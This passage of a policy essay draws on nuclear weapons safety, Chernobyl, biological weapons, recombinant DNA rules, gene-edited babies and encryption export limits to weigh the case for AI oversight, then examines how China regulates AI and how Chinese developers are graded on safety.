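On 24 January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. An explosion would have been 260 times as powerful as the one at Hiroshima, according to the Los Angeles Times' *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (2013).

According to the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014), the plane's breakup pulled out the bombs' safety pins, which a crew member normally removes. One bomb's parachute opened and its arming sequence began, but a switch still set to "safe" kept it from exploding. The other bomb fell without its parachute. The impact turned its switch to "armed" but, by luck, broke the contacts the bomb needed to fire.

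Investigators at Sandia, the laboratory that did much of the work on nuclear weapons safety, reported that the first bomb's switch had worked as designed. But in 1969 Parker Jones, who supervised weapons safety there, said that only a "simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had prevented a catastrophe, according to KVPR (2013). The same type of switch had failed in other incidents.

In 1958 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's senior military officers, called the risk of an accidental nuclear explosion negligible, and a briefing officer told Eisenhower that it "approaches zero". But a Sandia study a year later concluded that absolute safety was impossible if the weapons had to be ready to use. Blair (2014), reviewing Eric Schlosser's history *Command and Control*, adds that secrecy hid the dangers even from presidents and defense secretaries.

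After more accidents, officials decided in the late 1960s that the yearly risk of an accidental nuclear explosion must not exceed one in a million for an arsenal of ten thousand weapons or more. In the mid-1970s Sandia's experts found that they couldn't calculate the risk for weapons in some kinds of accident. Senior officials replied, in effect, that nothing had exploded so far and further study would be enough. The experts persisted and named four weapons that needed urgent attention. The Pentagon accepted their recommendations in principle in 1979, but all four weapons remained a concern.

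This record gives supporters of firm oversight good evidence. The people in charge of the weapons were the most confident in them, and specialists from a separate organization found the faults. A numerical standard did little until someone checked the weapons against it, which is another reason to prefer audits to published frameworks. But Sandia's engineers could take a bomb apart and trace the path of an electric current through it. An AI auditor can examine a model's behavior but can't yet find most of its faults by tracing its internal workings.

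### Locks on American warheads

In late 1960 members of Congress toured American nuclear weapons at NATO bases in Europe. At one German airfield they found a German pilot sitting in a plane loaded with American bombs that were ready to use. According to Columbia University's history of nuclear weapon locks, the only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a rifle. The visitors recommended coded locks, later called permissive action links.

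The Joint Chiefs objected to putting coded locks on nuclear weapons. A 1961 State Department memo summarized their view as "all is well with the atomic stockpile program", according to Common Dreams' *Almost Everything in Dr. Strangelove Was True* (2014). Their chairman, General Lyman Lemnitzer, gave the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962) a better argument. He said a nuclear war would wreck communications, and American troops might be unable to fire their weapons because the headquarters with the code had been destroyed. He also said that a device hurried into service could "in effect" disarm the country. He accepted locks where foreign forces might seize a weapon, and the committee's chairman agreed with him that weapons wholly in American hands did not need them.

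Kennedy had already ordered the locks in June 1962. His order, in the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), covered all American warheads assigned to NATO commands, whether American or allied forces would fire them. His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had told him that the locks were so simple that they would not make the weapons less reliable. If speed mattered most, the American officer beside the weapon could keep the code. The program cost about $23 million, or roughly 0.05% of a year's defense budget.

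Lemnitzer's objection resembles premise 3, because he thought a safety device would slow the country down when it most needed speed. Wiesner answered by keeping the lock but changing who held the code. Many disputes about AI rules may have similar solutions. For example, a rule could require a company to report an incident within 72 hours but let it keep working in the meantime.

Even after the president ordered locks for nuclear weapons, the work remained unfinished for years. The Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) records that the Pentagon put off a decision on locks for the Minuteman missiles in August 1963. In 1974, during a quarrel between two NATO members, the defense secretary learned that many of the smaller nuclear weapons in Europe still had no locks.

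Minuteman crews eventually had a panel for entering an unlocking code. According to Blair (2015), a former launch officer, the code was eight zeros until 1977, and every crew knew it. The Air Force told Congress that no such code had ever been used, but Blair quotes an instruction in a 1973 manual to keep the switches at 00000000. The Air Force introduced real codes when it wanted to save money by employing fewer crews, which meant letting one officer sleep on duty while the other kept watch.

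The eight zeros show the risk of requiring a safeguard without testing it. The Air Force could point to a panel on the wall as proof of compliance, much as an AI developer could point to a published framework that its engineers ignore. Commanders accepted locks more readily once they saw a use for them, such as scattering weapons in a crisis without losing control of them.

The United States adopted the locks without a Soviet promise to do the same, and they did not prevent it from building more warheads. That supports firm oversight where a precaution imposes little burden. It is little evidence about rules that would delay AI development, because putting a lock on a finished weapon does not delay the design of the next one.

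### Telling a rival how to be safe

The American government wanted Soviet weapons to have locks too, because an unauthorized Soviet launch would have hit American cities. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described the American locks in a public speech, partly so that Soviet officials would hear about them. He revealed the idea and its purpose but not the design. It is unclear how much this influenced Soviet engineers.

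The United States and the Soviet Union went further in September 1971, when they agreed to keep improving their safeguards against accidental or unauthorized use and to notify each other at once of an accident that could lead to nuclear war. Each country chose its own safeguards, and neither inspected the other's. The AI incident channel that Trump and Xi endorsed in 2026 is similar, except that governments would learn of AI incidents from companies, while in 1971 they could learn of nuclear accidents from their own armed forces.

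Sharing is harder when a safety method also reveals how to build a better weapon. In the 1990s the Clinton administration reportedly turned down a Chinese request for help with warhead locks for that reason. Cooperation on civilian nuclear safety and security was easier. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, recalls that China came late to the field and was eager to learn from the Americans. NTI (2026) reports that the two countries opened a nuclear security center outside Beijing in 2016, but that rivalry has since derailed official contacts and left the work to non-governmental experts. Sharing AI safety research that also makes models more capable would be more like sharing warhead locks than cooperating on reactor safety.

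### Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, during a badly planned safety test. The operators broke rules, but the design was also at fault. As cooling water turned to steam, the reaction sped up. The control rods were meant to stop the reaction, but their graphite tips briefly strengthened it as the rods entered the core. Soviet engineers had seen this effect at another plant in 1983, but nobody properly warned the operators at Chernobyl.

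The reactor also lacked the full containment building that most Western reactors had. Such a building kept nearly all the radioactive material inside when part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. An advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency concluded in 1992 that Soviet regulators had been too weak and too dependent on the industry to force improvements.

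The 1986 Chernobyl accident killed about 30 people within months, and the authorities moved more than 100,000 from their homes that year. Estimates of later cancer deaths run into the thousands. Mikhail Gorbachev, then the Soviet leader, later wrote that the accident was perhaps the real cause of the Soviet Union's collapse.

The 1986 Chernobyl disaster is the clearest example from nuclear history of carelessness harming the careless country first, and neglecting safety did not win the Soviet Union any race. But the fallout also reached Sweden and much of the rest of Europe, and Italians voted against nuclear power the following year. American rules can't protect American AI companies from the public's reaction to a Chinese AI accident, just as they could not have protected Italy's nuclear industry from a Soviet reactor accident.

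A reactor failure starts at one site, and engineers can often trace the cause and correct it in other reactors of the same design, as they did after Chernobyl. Copies of a faulty AI model can run in many countries at once. Regulators also have much less experience with any one AI model, because developers release new ones every few months, while reactors of one design run for decades.

### Whether safety rules priced out American reactors

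Opponents of regulation also cite nuclear history, arguing that safety rules made reactors so slow and expensive to build that the United States gave up an industry it had created. American utilities ordered no new reactors for about thirty years after 1978, while China has built nearly sixty, most of them since 2010.

Rules raised the cost of building nuclear plants. Regulators often changed their requirements during construction, so builders had to tear out finished work, and every month of delay added interest. But orders for new plants had collapsed before the accident at Three Mile Island brought stricter rules, as demand for electricity grew more slowly and interest rates rose. In a 2020 study in the journal *Joule*, Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found that indirect expenses, such as supervising workers, accounted for more than half of the rise in construction costs between 1976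 and 1987. Safety rules may have caused some of those expenses, so the study suggests that regulation deserves less of the blame but does not establish how much less.

China and the United States have both built the AP1000, an American reactor designed by Westinghouse. The AP1000s at Sanmen and Haiyang in China took about nine years to build, from 2009 to 2018. The first of two at the Vogtle plant in Georgia took about ten, and the pair cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate. The reactors in both countries were delayed because they were the first of their kind. China then kept building, and Pan's *A Brief History of U.S.-China Nuclear Diplomacy* shows its own version of the design under construction at Haiyang. In the United States, nobody was lined up to build the next one, so utilities lost much of the benefit of practice.

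For AI, the lesson is mainly about how governments write rules. A requirement that changes halfway through a project costs far more than one developers know in advance, which favors a stable federal law over many changing state laws. This is also a reason not to license each model separately. Disclosure and yearly audits are much less like the reactor rules that caused the trouble. The stakes of falling behind also differ between reactors and AI, since a country that buys reactors late still gets the same electricity and loses mostly exports and skills.

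China's speed may have come partly from weaker oversight. New Paradigms Forum, a website run by the former State Department official Christopher Ford, argues that Chinese officials put expansion ahead of safety and that their regulators couldn't keep up. But after the accident at Fukushima in Japan in March 2011, China's government stopped approving new reactors for about a year and a half, inspected its existing ones and later resumed approvals at a slower pace. This is some evidence that Beijing would sometimes delay a strategic industry for safety without an American promise to slow down, although in this case it did so only after a disaster in a neighboring country.

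## What biological weapons, genetic engineering and encryption show

The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated most of their nuclear limits. Biological weapons are a harder test of one-sided restraint, because the United States gave them up on its own and the Soviet Union then secretly built the largest germ-weapons program in history. Genetic engineering, human embryo editing and encryption are better guides to AI oversight, because in those cases governments made rules for scientists and companies.

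### Why Nixon gave up germ weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would never use biological weapons and would limit its research to defenses against them. American scientists had worked on the weapons for 25 years and had only just succeeded, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*. Over the next three years the country destroyed its whole stockpile.

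Nixon's advisers doubted that biological weapons were much use. The National Security Council's minutes, *NSC Review Group Meeting* (1969), record the case against the lethal ones as summarized by Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser. A country attacked with germs would need time to notice and to strike back, and its enemy would take still longer to fall ill. Kissinger also asked why the United States would need germs if it was already using nuclear weapons. Rear Admiral Frank Vannoy, representing the Joint Chiefs of Staff, replied that it depended on how much destruction one wanted.

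Everyone at the meeting agreed that a country could acquire germ weapons before nuclear ones. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who advised Kissinger, concluded that a superpower should therefore discourage germ weapons. If the United States perfected a cheap weapon of mass destruction, he reasoned, it would show poorer countries how to threaten Americans.

The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep the weapons. Vannoy warned that if a treaty cut nuclear arsenals deeply, the United States might face a strong Soviet germ arsenal with nothing to match it. He also said that without on-site inspections, Americans had "zero capability" to tell whether another country could produce such weapons. The CIA's representative agreed. Nixon gave up the weapons anyway, with no means of checking whether the Soviet Union would do the same. His officials thought that restarting production from scratch would take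 two to three years.

### The Soviet program

Kissinger's order putting Nixon's decision into effect, *National Security Decision Memorandum 35*, also committed the United States to a British draft treaty, which led to the Biological Weapons Convention. Governments signed the convention in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975. It banned the development and production of biological weapons but provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it while massively expanding its biological weapons program, as the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* notes. About 65,000 people worked on the program, according to Strategic Studies Quarterly's review of *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a 2012 history by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas.

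*The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) suggests that Soviet leaders did not see Nixon's decision as an opening. In the late 1960s the Soviet program was achieving so little that, according to one of its scientists, the military considered closing it. Then Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious biochemist with access to the leadership, argued that the Americans would probably use genetic engineering to make new weapons. Soviet biology had fallen far behind under Stalin and Khrushchev, who backed the false theories of the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, and Ovchinnikov wanted money to catch up. He reportedly said that the Central Committee would never pay for ten drugs but would fully support one weapon.

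Russia still keeps the documents secret, so Zilinskas relies heavily on interviews with scientists who had no access to top-level decisions, and his account of Soviet motives is partly inference. If he is right, the Soviet program might well have expanded even if Nixon had kept the American weapons, since a continuing American program would have given Ovchinnikov a better argument for expanding it.

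Soviet officials don't seem to have believed that Nixon had ended the American germ weapons program. The former weapons scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed had all heard at KGB briefings that the United States was still developing such weapons. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured former American weapons laboratories, which the government was converting to cancer research, and complained that the visit was superficial.

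American intelligence may have deepened this disbelief. According to the Bangor Daily News' *Book details soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), Leitenberg and Zilinskas contend that American operatives spread false stories of a secret US program after 1969, and that Soviet officials increased anthrax production in response. Those stories would have undermined the example the United States wanted the Soviets to follow. Because Moscow doubted that American restraint was real, the episode can't show how it would have reacted to restraint it believed in.

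### The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and drifted over nearby streets and villages, killing at least 66 people. Soviet officials repeatedly blamed natural causes such as tainted meat, as the National Security Archive recounts. American officials suspected a weapons accident but couldn't prove it, and Meselson, who had helped to persuade Nixon, considered the meat story plausible.

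After the Soviet Union collapsed, Meselson and his colleagues went to the city and mapped where the victims had been on the day of the leak. Most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant. Boris Yeltsin, who had run the region for the Communist Party in 1979 and was now Russia's president, said the KGB had privately admitted a military cause. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that he had asked for the laboratories to be closed and later learned that the military had moved the work elsewhere.

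Proof of the wider program came from people inside it. Vladimir Pasechnik ran one of the main institutes of Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian organization, and defected to Britain in October 1989. He told The Spectator (1993) that he left out of disgust at his work on a plague strain meant to resist Western antibiotics. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, defected in 1992, according to CISSM (2013), a research center at the University of Maryland. Yeltsin admitted the program in April 1992 and banned it.

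The Soviet Union had by then violated the convention for about 17 years, and for most of that time nobody could prove it. This strongly supports David Sacks's argument that the United States shouldn't rely on a promise it can't verify. It also shows why some proposals for AI verification include protection for whistleblowers. When a secret program employs thousands of people, any of them might report it, though it took 14 years for a senior one to come forward.

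### What the cheating gained

Carus (2014), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a review of the Leitenberg and Zilinskas history, calls the Soviet violation possibly the most serious arms control failure of the Cold War. Someone who thinks the Soviet Union exploited American restraint can point to how it might have used the weapons. Zilinskas thinks they could have been used against Americans who survived a nuclear war. Many of the former weapons scientists named China as the likely target. Zilinskas judges that NATO countries would have been poorly prepared for a biological attack.

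But it is hard to find anything the Soviet Union gained. Carus notes that the two historians could describe only two weapons in detail, an explosive bomblet apparently based on an American design and a sprayer for aircraft. They concluded that Moscow never put a germ warhead into service on an intercontinental missile. Russia may still be hiding more, and Carus finds it hard to believe that so large a program produced so little. But a government can't openly deter or intimidate anyone with a weapon it denies having. The only people the program is known to have killed in large numbers were Soviet citizens.

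The Soviet Union cheated with very little risk of being caught, but it appears to have gained far less than a cheater does in a prisoner's dilemma, because biological weapons added little to what its nuclear missiles could already do.

The second reading, that the United States lost nothing it needed by holding back, is therefore better. Americans were vulnerable to Soviet germs, but having their own germ weapons wouldn't have cured people who were infected. Vaccines, antibiotics and detectors would have helped, and Nixon's decision left the country free to develop them. The real American failures were in intelligence and preparation, which a germ arsenal wouldn't have fixed.

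This reading is hard to apply to a general slowdown in AI. Nuclear weapons made germ weapons nearly redundant, but a country with a weaker AI model has no obvious substitute for a strong one. If China cheated on an agreement to slow down, it could use its better model in factories and cyber operations without admitting how it got the model. The biological case is a much better argument for giving up one especially dangerous use of AI, such as designing pathogens, than for pausing AI development.

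### The rules on recombinant DNA

While Ovchinnikov was promoting genetic engineering as a source of weapons, American biologists were limiting their own work with recombinant DNA, which is genetic material joined from different organisms. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would have put DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumors, into bacteria. Scientists generally complied, although no law required it.

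About 140 people, mostly biologists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference center in California, and replaced the moratorium with precautions that depended on an experiment's risk. Soviet scientists attended. Safer experiments could go ahead in ordinary laboratories. More dangerous ones needed sealed rooms and bacteria too weak to survive outside them, and scientists were not to do the most dangerous ones.

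The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, turned these ideas into detailed guidelines in June 1976. Researchers who took NIH money had to follow the guidelines, while companies did so voluntarily. Congress considered stricter laws in 1977 and 1978 but passed none. As experiments failed to reveal the feared dangers, NIH relaxed the guidelines, first in January 1979 and then several more times. By the early 1980s most experiments needed no special permission.

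The guidelines did delay some researchers. In 1978 Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard wanted to put the human insulin gene into bacteria, which required the strictest level of containment. The group had to take its experiment to Porton Down, a British government laboratory that had once developed germ weapons, where the attempt failed because of contamination. A rival team from Genentech, a private company, and a California hospital succeeded that summer. It built the gene from chemicals instead of copying human DNA, so the strictest rules didn't apply. Regulation affected which American team succeeded first, but the United States didn't lose its lead to another country.

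The American industry didn't fall behind. Human insulin, the first drug made with recombinant DNA, went on sale in the United States in the early 1980s. In 1984 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment judged that the United States led the world in commercial biotechnology and that Japan was its most serious competitor. Cambridge, Massachusetts, became one of the industry's main centers even though its city council had halted the riskier experiments in 1976 and then passed its own safety law.

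This doesn't prove that the rules helped. American companies also had well-funded public research and plenty of venture capital, and a 1980 Supreme Court decision let them patent modified organisms. Britain and Japan adopted controls as well, so their scientists were restricted too. But the history counts against two claims made for light oversight. The United States kept its lead through a seven-month pause and several years of strict rules, and those rules were relaxed when the evidence changed, which is the opposite of the ratchet Rohit Krishnan describes.

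The comparison with AI is weakest when it comes to who had to agree. Most of the biologists worked at universities and depended on the same few funders. NIH could withhold a grant from a careless professor, but no federal agency funds OpenAI's research on that scale. Berg wrote in a 2008 essay in *Nature* that researchers in public institutions could speak freely, while those with commercial ties might not.

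### Gene-edited babies in China

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. He had tried to make them resistant to HIV by disabling a gene that the virus uses to enter cells. Such changes can pass to later generations, and nobody knew whether the editing had caused other damage.

Since 2003, China's health ministry had forbidden fertility clinics to alter the genes of embryos meant for a pregnancy, but the penalties were weak. Chinese scientists condemned He Jiankui within days of the news, and investigators in Guangdong province found that he had forged an ethical approval. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison for practicing medicine illegally.

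The government then made the rules much stricter. A new civil code required researchers working on human genes and embryos to respect health, ethics and the public interest. Since March 2021 it has been a crime in China to implant an edited or cloned human embryo, with up to seven years in prison in the worst cases. In 2024 the science ministry again ruled out clinical use of edited embryos in its ethics guidelines.

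The United States had acted first, in December 2015, when Congress used a spending law to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering any trial that would start a pregnancy with edited embryos. No American industry suffered for it, and Beijing doesn't seem to have treated American caution as an opportunity. But there is little sign that it was copying American law either. It acted after a scandal that embarrassed Chinese science abroad, just as it had stopped approving reactors after Fukushima.

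Shared standards made that embarrassment worse. The Chinese Academy of Sciences had joined American and British academies in holding a summit on gene editing in December 2015, where the organizers called it irresponsible to proceed before scientists had settled the safety questions. He had broken a standard that China's own scientific establishment had helped to set. This is modest evidence that scientific contacts can influence Chinese regulation without a treaty. It is weaker evidence about technologies that increase national power, because a few edited babies would not have strengthened China's army or economy. The case also shows that a written rule failed until the government attached a serious penalty to it.

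### American limits on encryption exports

Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. For most of the 1990s, American companies could sell strong encryption at home but needed a license, often hard to get, to export it. The government wanted its intelligence agencies to be able to read foreign messages. The only software companies could easily export used 40-bit keys, of which there are about 1.1 trillion.

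A 40-bit key was too short to be secure. In August 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, used about 120 computers to find the key to a message encrypted by the export version of Netscape's web browser. It took eight days. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 56-bit key would have taken the same computers over 1,400 years. But in 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in under three days. Netscape's American customers had 128-bit keys, which were far beyond the reach of either method.

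Foreign companies sold strong encryption that American firms couldn't freely export. Brokat, a German firm founded in 1994, sold banks software that added it to the weak browsers Americans were allowed to export. In 1999 Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. At least 167 of them used strong methods subject to the American export limits.

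It is less clear how much business American firms lost.

| Who made the estimate | Finding |
|---|---|
| Computer Systems Policy Project, an industry group, 1995 | $30–60 billion of lost revenue by 2000 |
| Commerce Department and National Security Agency, 1996 | Probably negligible effect on market shares in general software, more in specialized security products |
| National Research Council, 1996 | At least a few hundred million dollars a year |

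The National Research Council's estimate of lost sales is the most credible, because the industry group wanted the limits lifted and the National Security Agency wanted to keep them. The loss was a small part of the software industry's sales, and American companies continued to dominate the world market for browsers and operating systems. But the limits provided less and less security, because a foreign government or criminal could buy strong encryption elsewhere or download it.

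The Clinton administration loosened its limits on encryption exports in stages. It first let companies export 56-bit products if they promised to add a way for the authorities to recover keys, then dropped that condition in 1998. In January 2000 it allowed the export of most retail products with keys of any length after a single government review. Foreign competition was one reason. Other reasons were that internet commerce needed strong encryption, many members of Congress supported a bill to end the limits, and a federal appeals court had ruled in 1999 that restrictions on publishing encryption code violated free speech.

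The limits left Americans exposed to attack long after the rule ended. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could trick some browsers into using the old export-strength keys, which many websites still accepted.

The encryption case clearly favors light oversight. The government burdened American companies, which lost some customers to foreign competitors, and the technology spread anyway. Officials took most of a decade to correct the mistake. A rule that barred American companies from releasing open AI models while Chinese companies released similar ones could go wrong in the same way. The comparison is weaker for a safety test. Weak encryption made American products worse, but foreign hospitals and banks may prefer a model that has passed a demanding test.

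### When one-sided restraint was cheap

Countries lost little by holding back when they had another way to do the same job. Nixon could give up biological weapons because the United States kept its nuclear weapons. For AI, this favors limiting specific dangerous abilities rather than general capability, since a company that removes a model's ability to help make viruses deadlier can still sell it to almost every customer.

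Restrictions cost more when foreign customers could easily buy the forbidden product elsewhere. The encryption limits had this problem, but the biologists avoided it because competing countries had adopted their own controls. The loss also depended on the kind of rule. A limit on what companies may sell sends buyers elsewhere at once, but a duty to report accidents doesn't change the product.

A third condition was how quickly the country could change course. The biologists reviewed their moratorium after seven months, and NIH began relaxing its guidelines within three years. The United States could have restarted germ-weapon production in two or three years, a tolerable delay for a weapon it didn't need. Three years would be far too long in AI, where a rival can match a breakthrough within months. A rule that slows AI developers therefore needs either a review within months or an official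 who can suspend it.

Trust in the rival mattered less than one might expect. The Soviet Union broke its promise on biological weapons for years, yet the United States lost little. American companies lost sales because of the encryption limits, but mostly to competitors in friendly countries such as Germany.

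## Whether China disregards safety rules

The argument for light oversight starts from the claim that China does not hold its AI developers to safety rules. People who say this can mean four different things:

- China has no rules for AI.
- China has rules but doesn't enforce them.
- Chinese rules protect the Communist Party and not the public.
- Chinese developers do less than American ones to prevent a catastrophe.

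China has binding AI rules and enforces them on products offered to its public. The rules protect both the Party and the public but barely address catastrophic risk. The evidence supports the claim that China disregards safety only when applied to its developers, but one leading American company does about as badly as they do.

### What Chinese law requires

Since August 2023, a company that wants to offer the Chinese public a chatbot, or any other generative AI that could sway opinion or mobilize people, has had to pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. According to AppInChina's *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, a company files a model that it developed, fine-tuned or runs itself, but registers an app that uses someone else's filed model. Many companies file twice, once with the CAC's central office for the algorithm and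 once with a provincial office for the generative service (Yin, Deng and colleagues 2026, *Cybersecurity 2026*).

The company has to test its model first, using a national standard that CSET has translated. Under the version in use from early 2024, the company writes at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, puts at least 1,000 of them to the model, and needs acceptable answers to 90%. It also writes a separate list of questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of a sample from that list. The model may refuse no more than 5% of a set of harmless questions, so that a company can't pass with a model that refuses everything.

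Filing typically takes two to five months, according to ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape*. None of the three American state laws requires developers to wait for approval before releasing a model, so Chinese rules are stricter in this respect. This difference also weakens the fallback argument that Chinese rules delay developers less than American ones would.

China has since added rules for particular problems.

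| Rule | In force since | What it requires | Main harm it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI measures | August 2023 | Security assessment and filing before a public launch | Banned political content, discrimination, false answers |
| Labelling measures | September 2025 | Visible labels and hidden markers on AI-generated material | Deception and fraud |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law | January 2026 | No new duties for AI companies | AI risks in general |
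| Rules on human-like services | July 2026 | No virtual partners for minors, among other duties | Emotional dependence |

The new AI clause in China's Cybersecurity Law places no new legal requirements on companies, according to *AI Safety in China #23* by Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy that advises Chinese developers on safety. The clause says the government will improve ethical norms for AI and strengthen risk monitoring and safety oversight, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*.

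The rules on human-like services, such as companion chatbots, affect companies more directly. According to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, they ban virtual partners for minors and impose other duties on providers, but officials dropped some duties from the draft because they would have been hard to carry out. Chinese regulators evidently consider the burden on industry too.

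### How officials enforce the rules

The public registry of AI services shows that companies comply with the filing rule. By the end of 2025 it listed 748 filed services, 446 of them added that year, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). AppInChina counts 988 at the end of June 2026, or about 40 new filings a month, slightly more than in 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information* notes that companies must also show the filing number on their product, so users and competitors can spot a service that hasn't filed.

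A list of approved services doesn't show how many officials rejected. Most evidence of punishment comes from the regulator itself, the CAC. In June 2025 it said that the first stage of a campaign against AI misuse had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products that broke the rules and about 960,000 pieces of illegal content. Many of those products were small apps.

The law firm Bird & Bird reports in *China TMT* that AI enforcement intensified significantly in late 2025. Part of its evidence is that the CAC added 73 services to the registry, but this is routine administration. The reaction of large companies is more convincing. The South China Morning Post reported in July 2026 that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable custom human-like agents as the new rules approached, and companies don't usually remove features to satisfy a rule they expect officials to ignore.

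The claim that China doesn't enforce its rules is mostly wrong, but what officials enforce has wide gaps. ChinaTalk notes that the filing system leaves out AI that companies use internally, military research and services offered abroad. A Chinese company could release a model to foreign customers while its application at home was still pending. The filing system also wouldn't have covered a model like the internal OpenAI one behind the July 2026 break-ins, which New York's law does cover.

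### Censorship, consumer protection and severe harm

Many critics say that "safety" in China means the safety of the Communist Party. Remler (2026), in *Red Lines*, a report for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, calls China's AI rules "an instrument of political control". He points out that AI systems must reflect "socialist core values" and refuse to generate content that "subverts state power", and that officials can demand access to training data and model parameters. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that parts of the official approach are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". For example, a chatbot that refuses to discuss the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square is following Chinese rules but not making the public safer.

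But the rules that protect the Party also deal with harms that worry consumers everywhere. The 2024 version of the testing standard puts eight of its 31 risks under socialist core values, and even those include terrorism and obscenity. Nine are forms of discrimination, five involve commercial misconduct, and seven involve violations of individual rights such as privacy. The last two are inaccurate and unreliable answers in services such as medical advice, where mistakes are dangerous. The rules also protect the public by requiring labels on faked videos and banning virtual partners for children.

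Censorship and consumer protection do little to prevent severe harm, meaning mass deaths, large cyberattacks or loss of control. Testing for severe harm requires measuring what a model can do, such as break into a network or help a novice grow a virus, whereas a content test checks whether it gives forbidden answers. Tests for severe harm would also need a higher pass mark. A 90% pass mark may be good enough for offensive jokes, but a model that gave working instructions for a pathogen one time in ten would be extremely dangerous.

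Chinese officials have started to discuss severe harm, mostly in documents that don't bind anyone. Two bodies under the CAC published a second edition of the AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025. It warned that AI could spread knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and that people could lose control of it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that the framework isn't binding but could preview technical standards and possibly regulations. Remler is less impressed, because the framework also lists "challenges to existing social order" as a risk.

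The CAC seems to prefer this method for now. It has not rushed to issue new binding rules since those on generative AI, and it keeps its influence by updating the framework yearly, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reports that a third edition followed in September 2026, when the regulator also drew attention to loss of control over AI and to AI's role in biological risks.

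Technical standards may turn some of this into tests. A new standards group for AI safety met for the first time in March 2026, and its chair, Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance", according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. The committee that drafts the standards proposes eight new ones in a separate report on AI agents. The report deals mainly with everyday problems such as data leaks, but also suggests limits on how far an agent may act alone.

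Preventing severe harm is still not a high priority in China, however. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, accepted in a 2025 report that people could lose control of very advanced AI. But it ranked the risk as a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. American federal law doesn't require tests for severe harm either.

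### How Chinese developers handle catastrophic risk

The broadest comparison of companies is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Seven experts, one of them from Beijing, graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. The table leaves out France's Mistral, which came last.

| Company | Overall grade | Current harms | Risk assessment | Safety framework |
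|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (US) | C+ | B- | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI (US) | C | C | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind (US) | C | C | C+ | C |
| Meta (US) | D+ | D- | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai (China) | D- | C- | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud (China) | D- | C- | F | D- |
| xAI (US) | F | F | D- | D |
| DeepSeek (China) | F | D- | F | F |

The five American companies average about 1.8 on the index's scale, where an A is worth 4, and the three Chinese companies average about 0.7. Most of the gap comes from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, since Meta and xAI average only about 1.0.

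Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud beat Meta on current harms but fail on risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous abilities. One would expect this of companies whose regulator focuses more on content than on catastrophic risk. The reviewers also thought that the Chinese companies' ratings largely reflected government regulation and not the companies' own leadership on safety. After visiting China's largest AI conference, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) similarly report in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* that Chinese laboratories treat safety as a matter of compliance.

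The index reflects the institute's campaign for slower AI development, since companies get credit for endorsing a 2025 statement on superintelligence. They also get credit for answering the institute's survey. The four lowest scorers, Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, didn't answer it. Some of them may do safety work they don't disclose, but outsiders can't rely on work they don't know about, so a low grade for secrecy is still informative.

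None of the three Chinese companies had published a safety framework by June 2026. In May 2024, Z.ai, then called Zhipu, signed international commitments in Seoul that included a promise to publish one. Chinese companies have made other voluntary promises, and Concordia AI describes one by 13 firms about the safety of AI agents. Promises like these are hard to check unless a company explains what it will test for and what result would stop a release.

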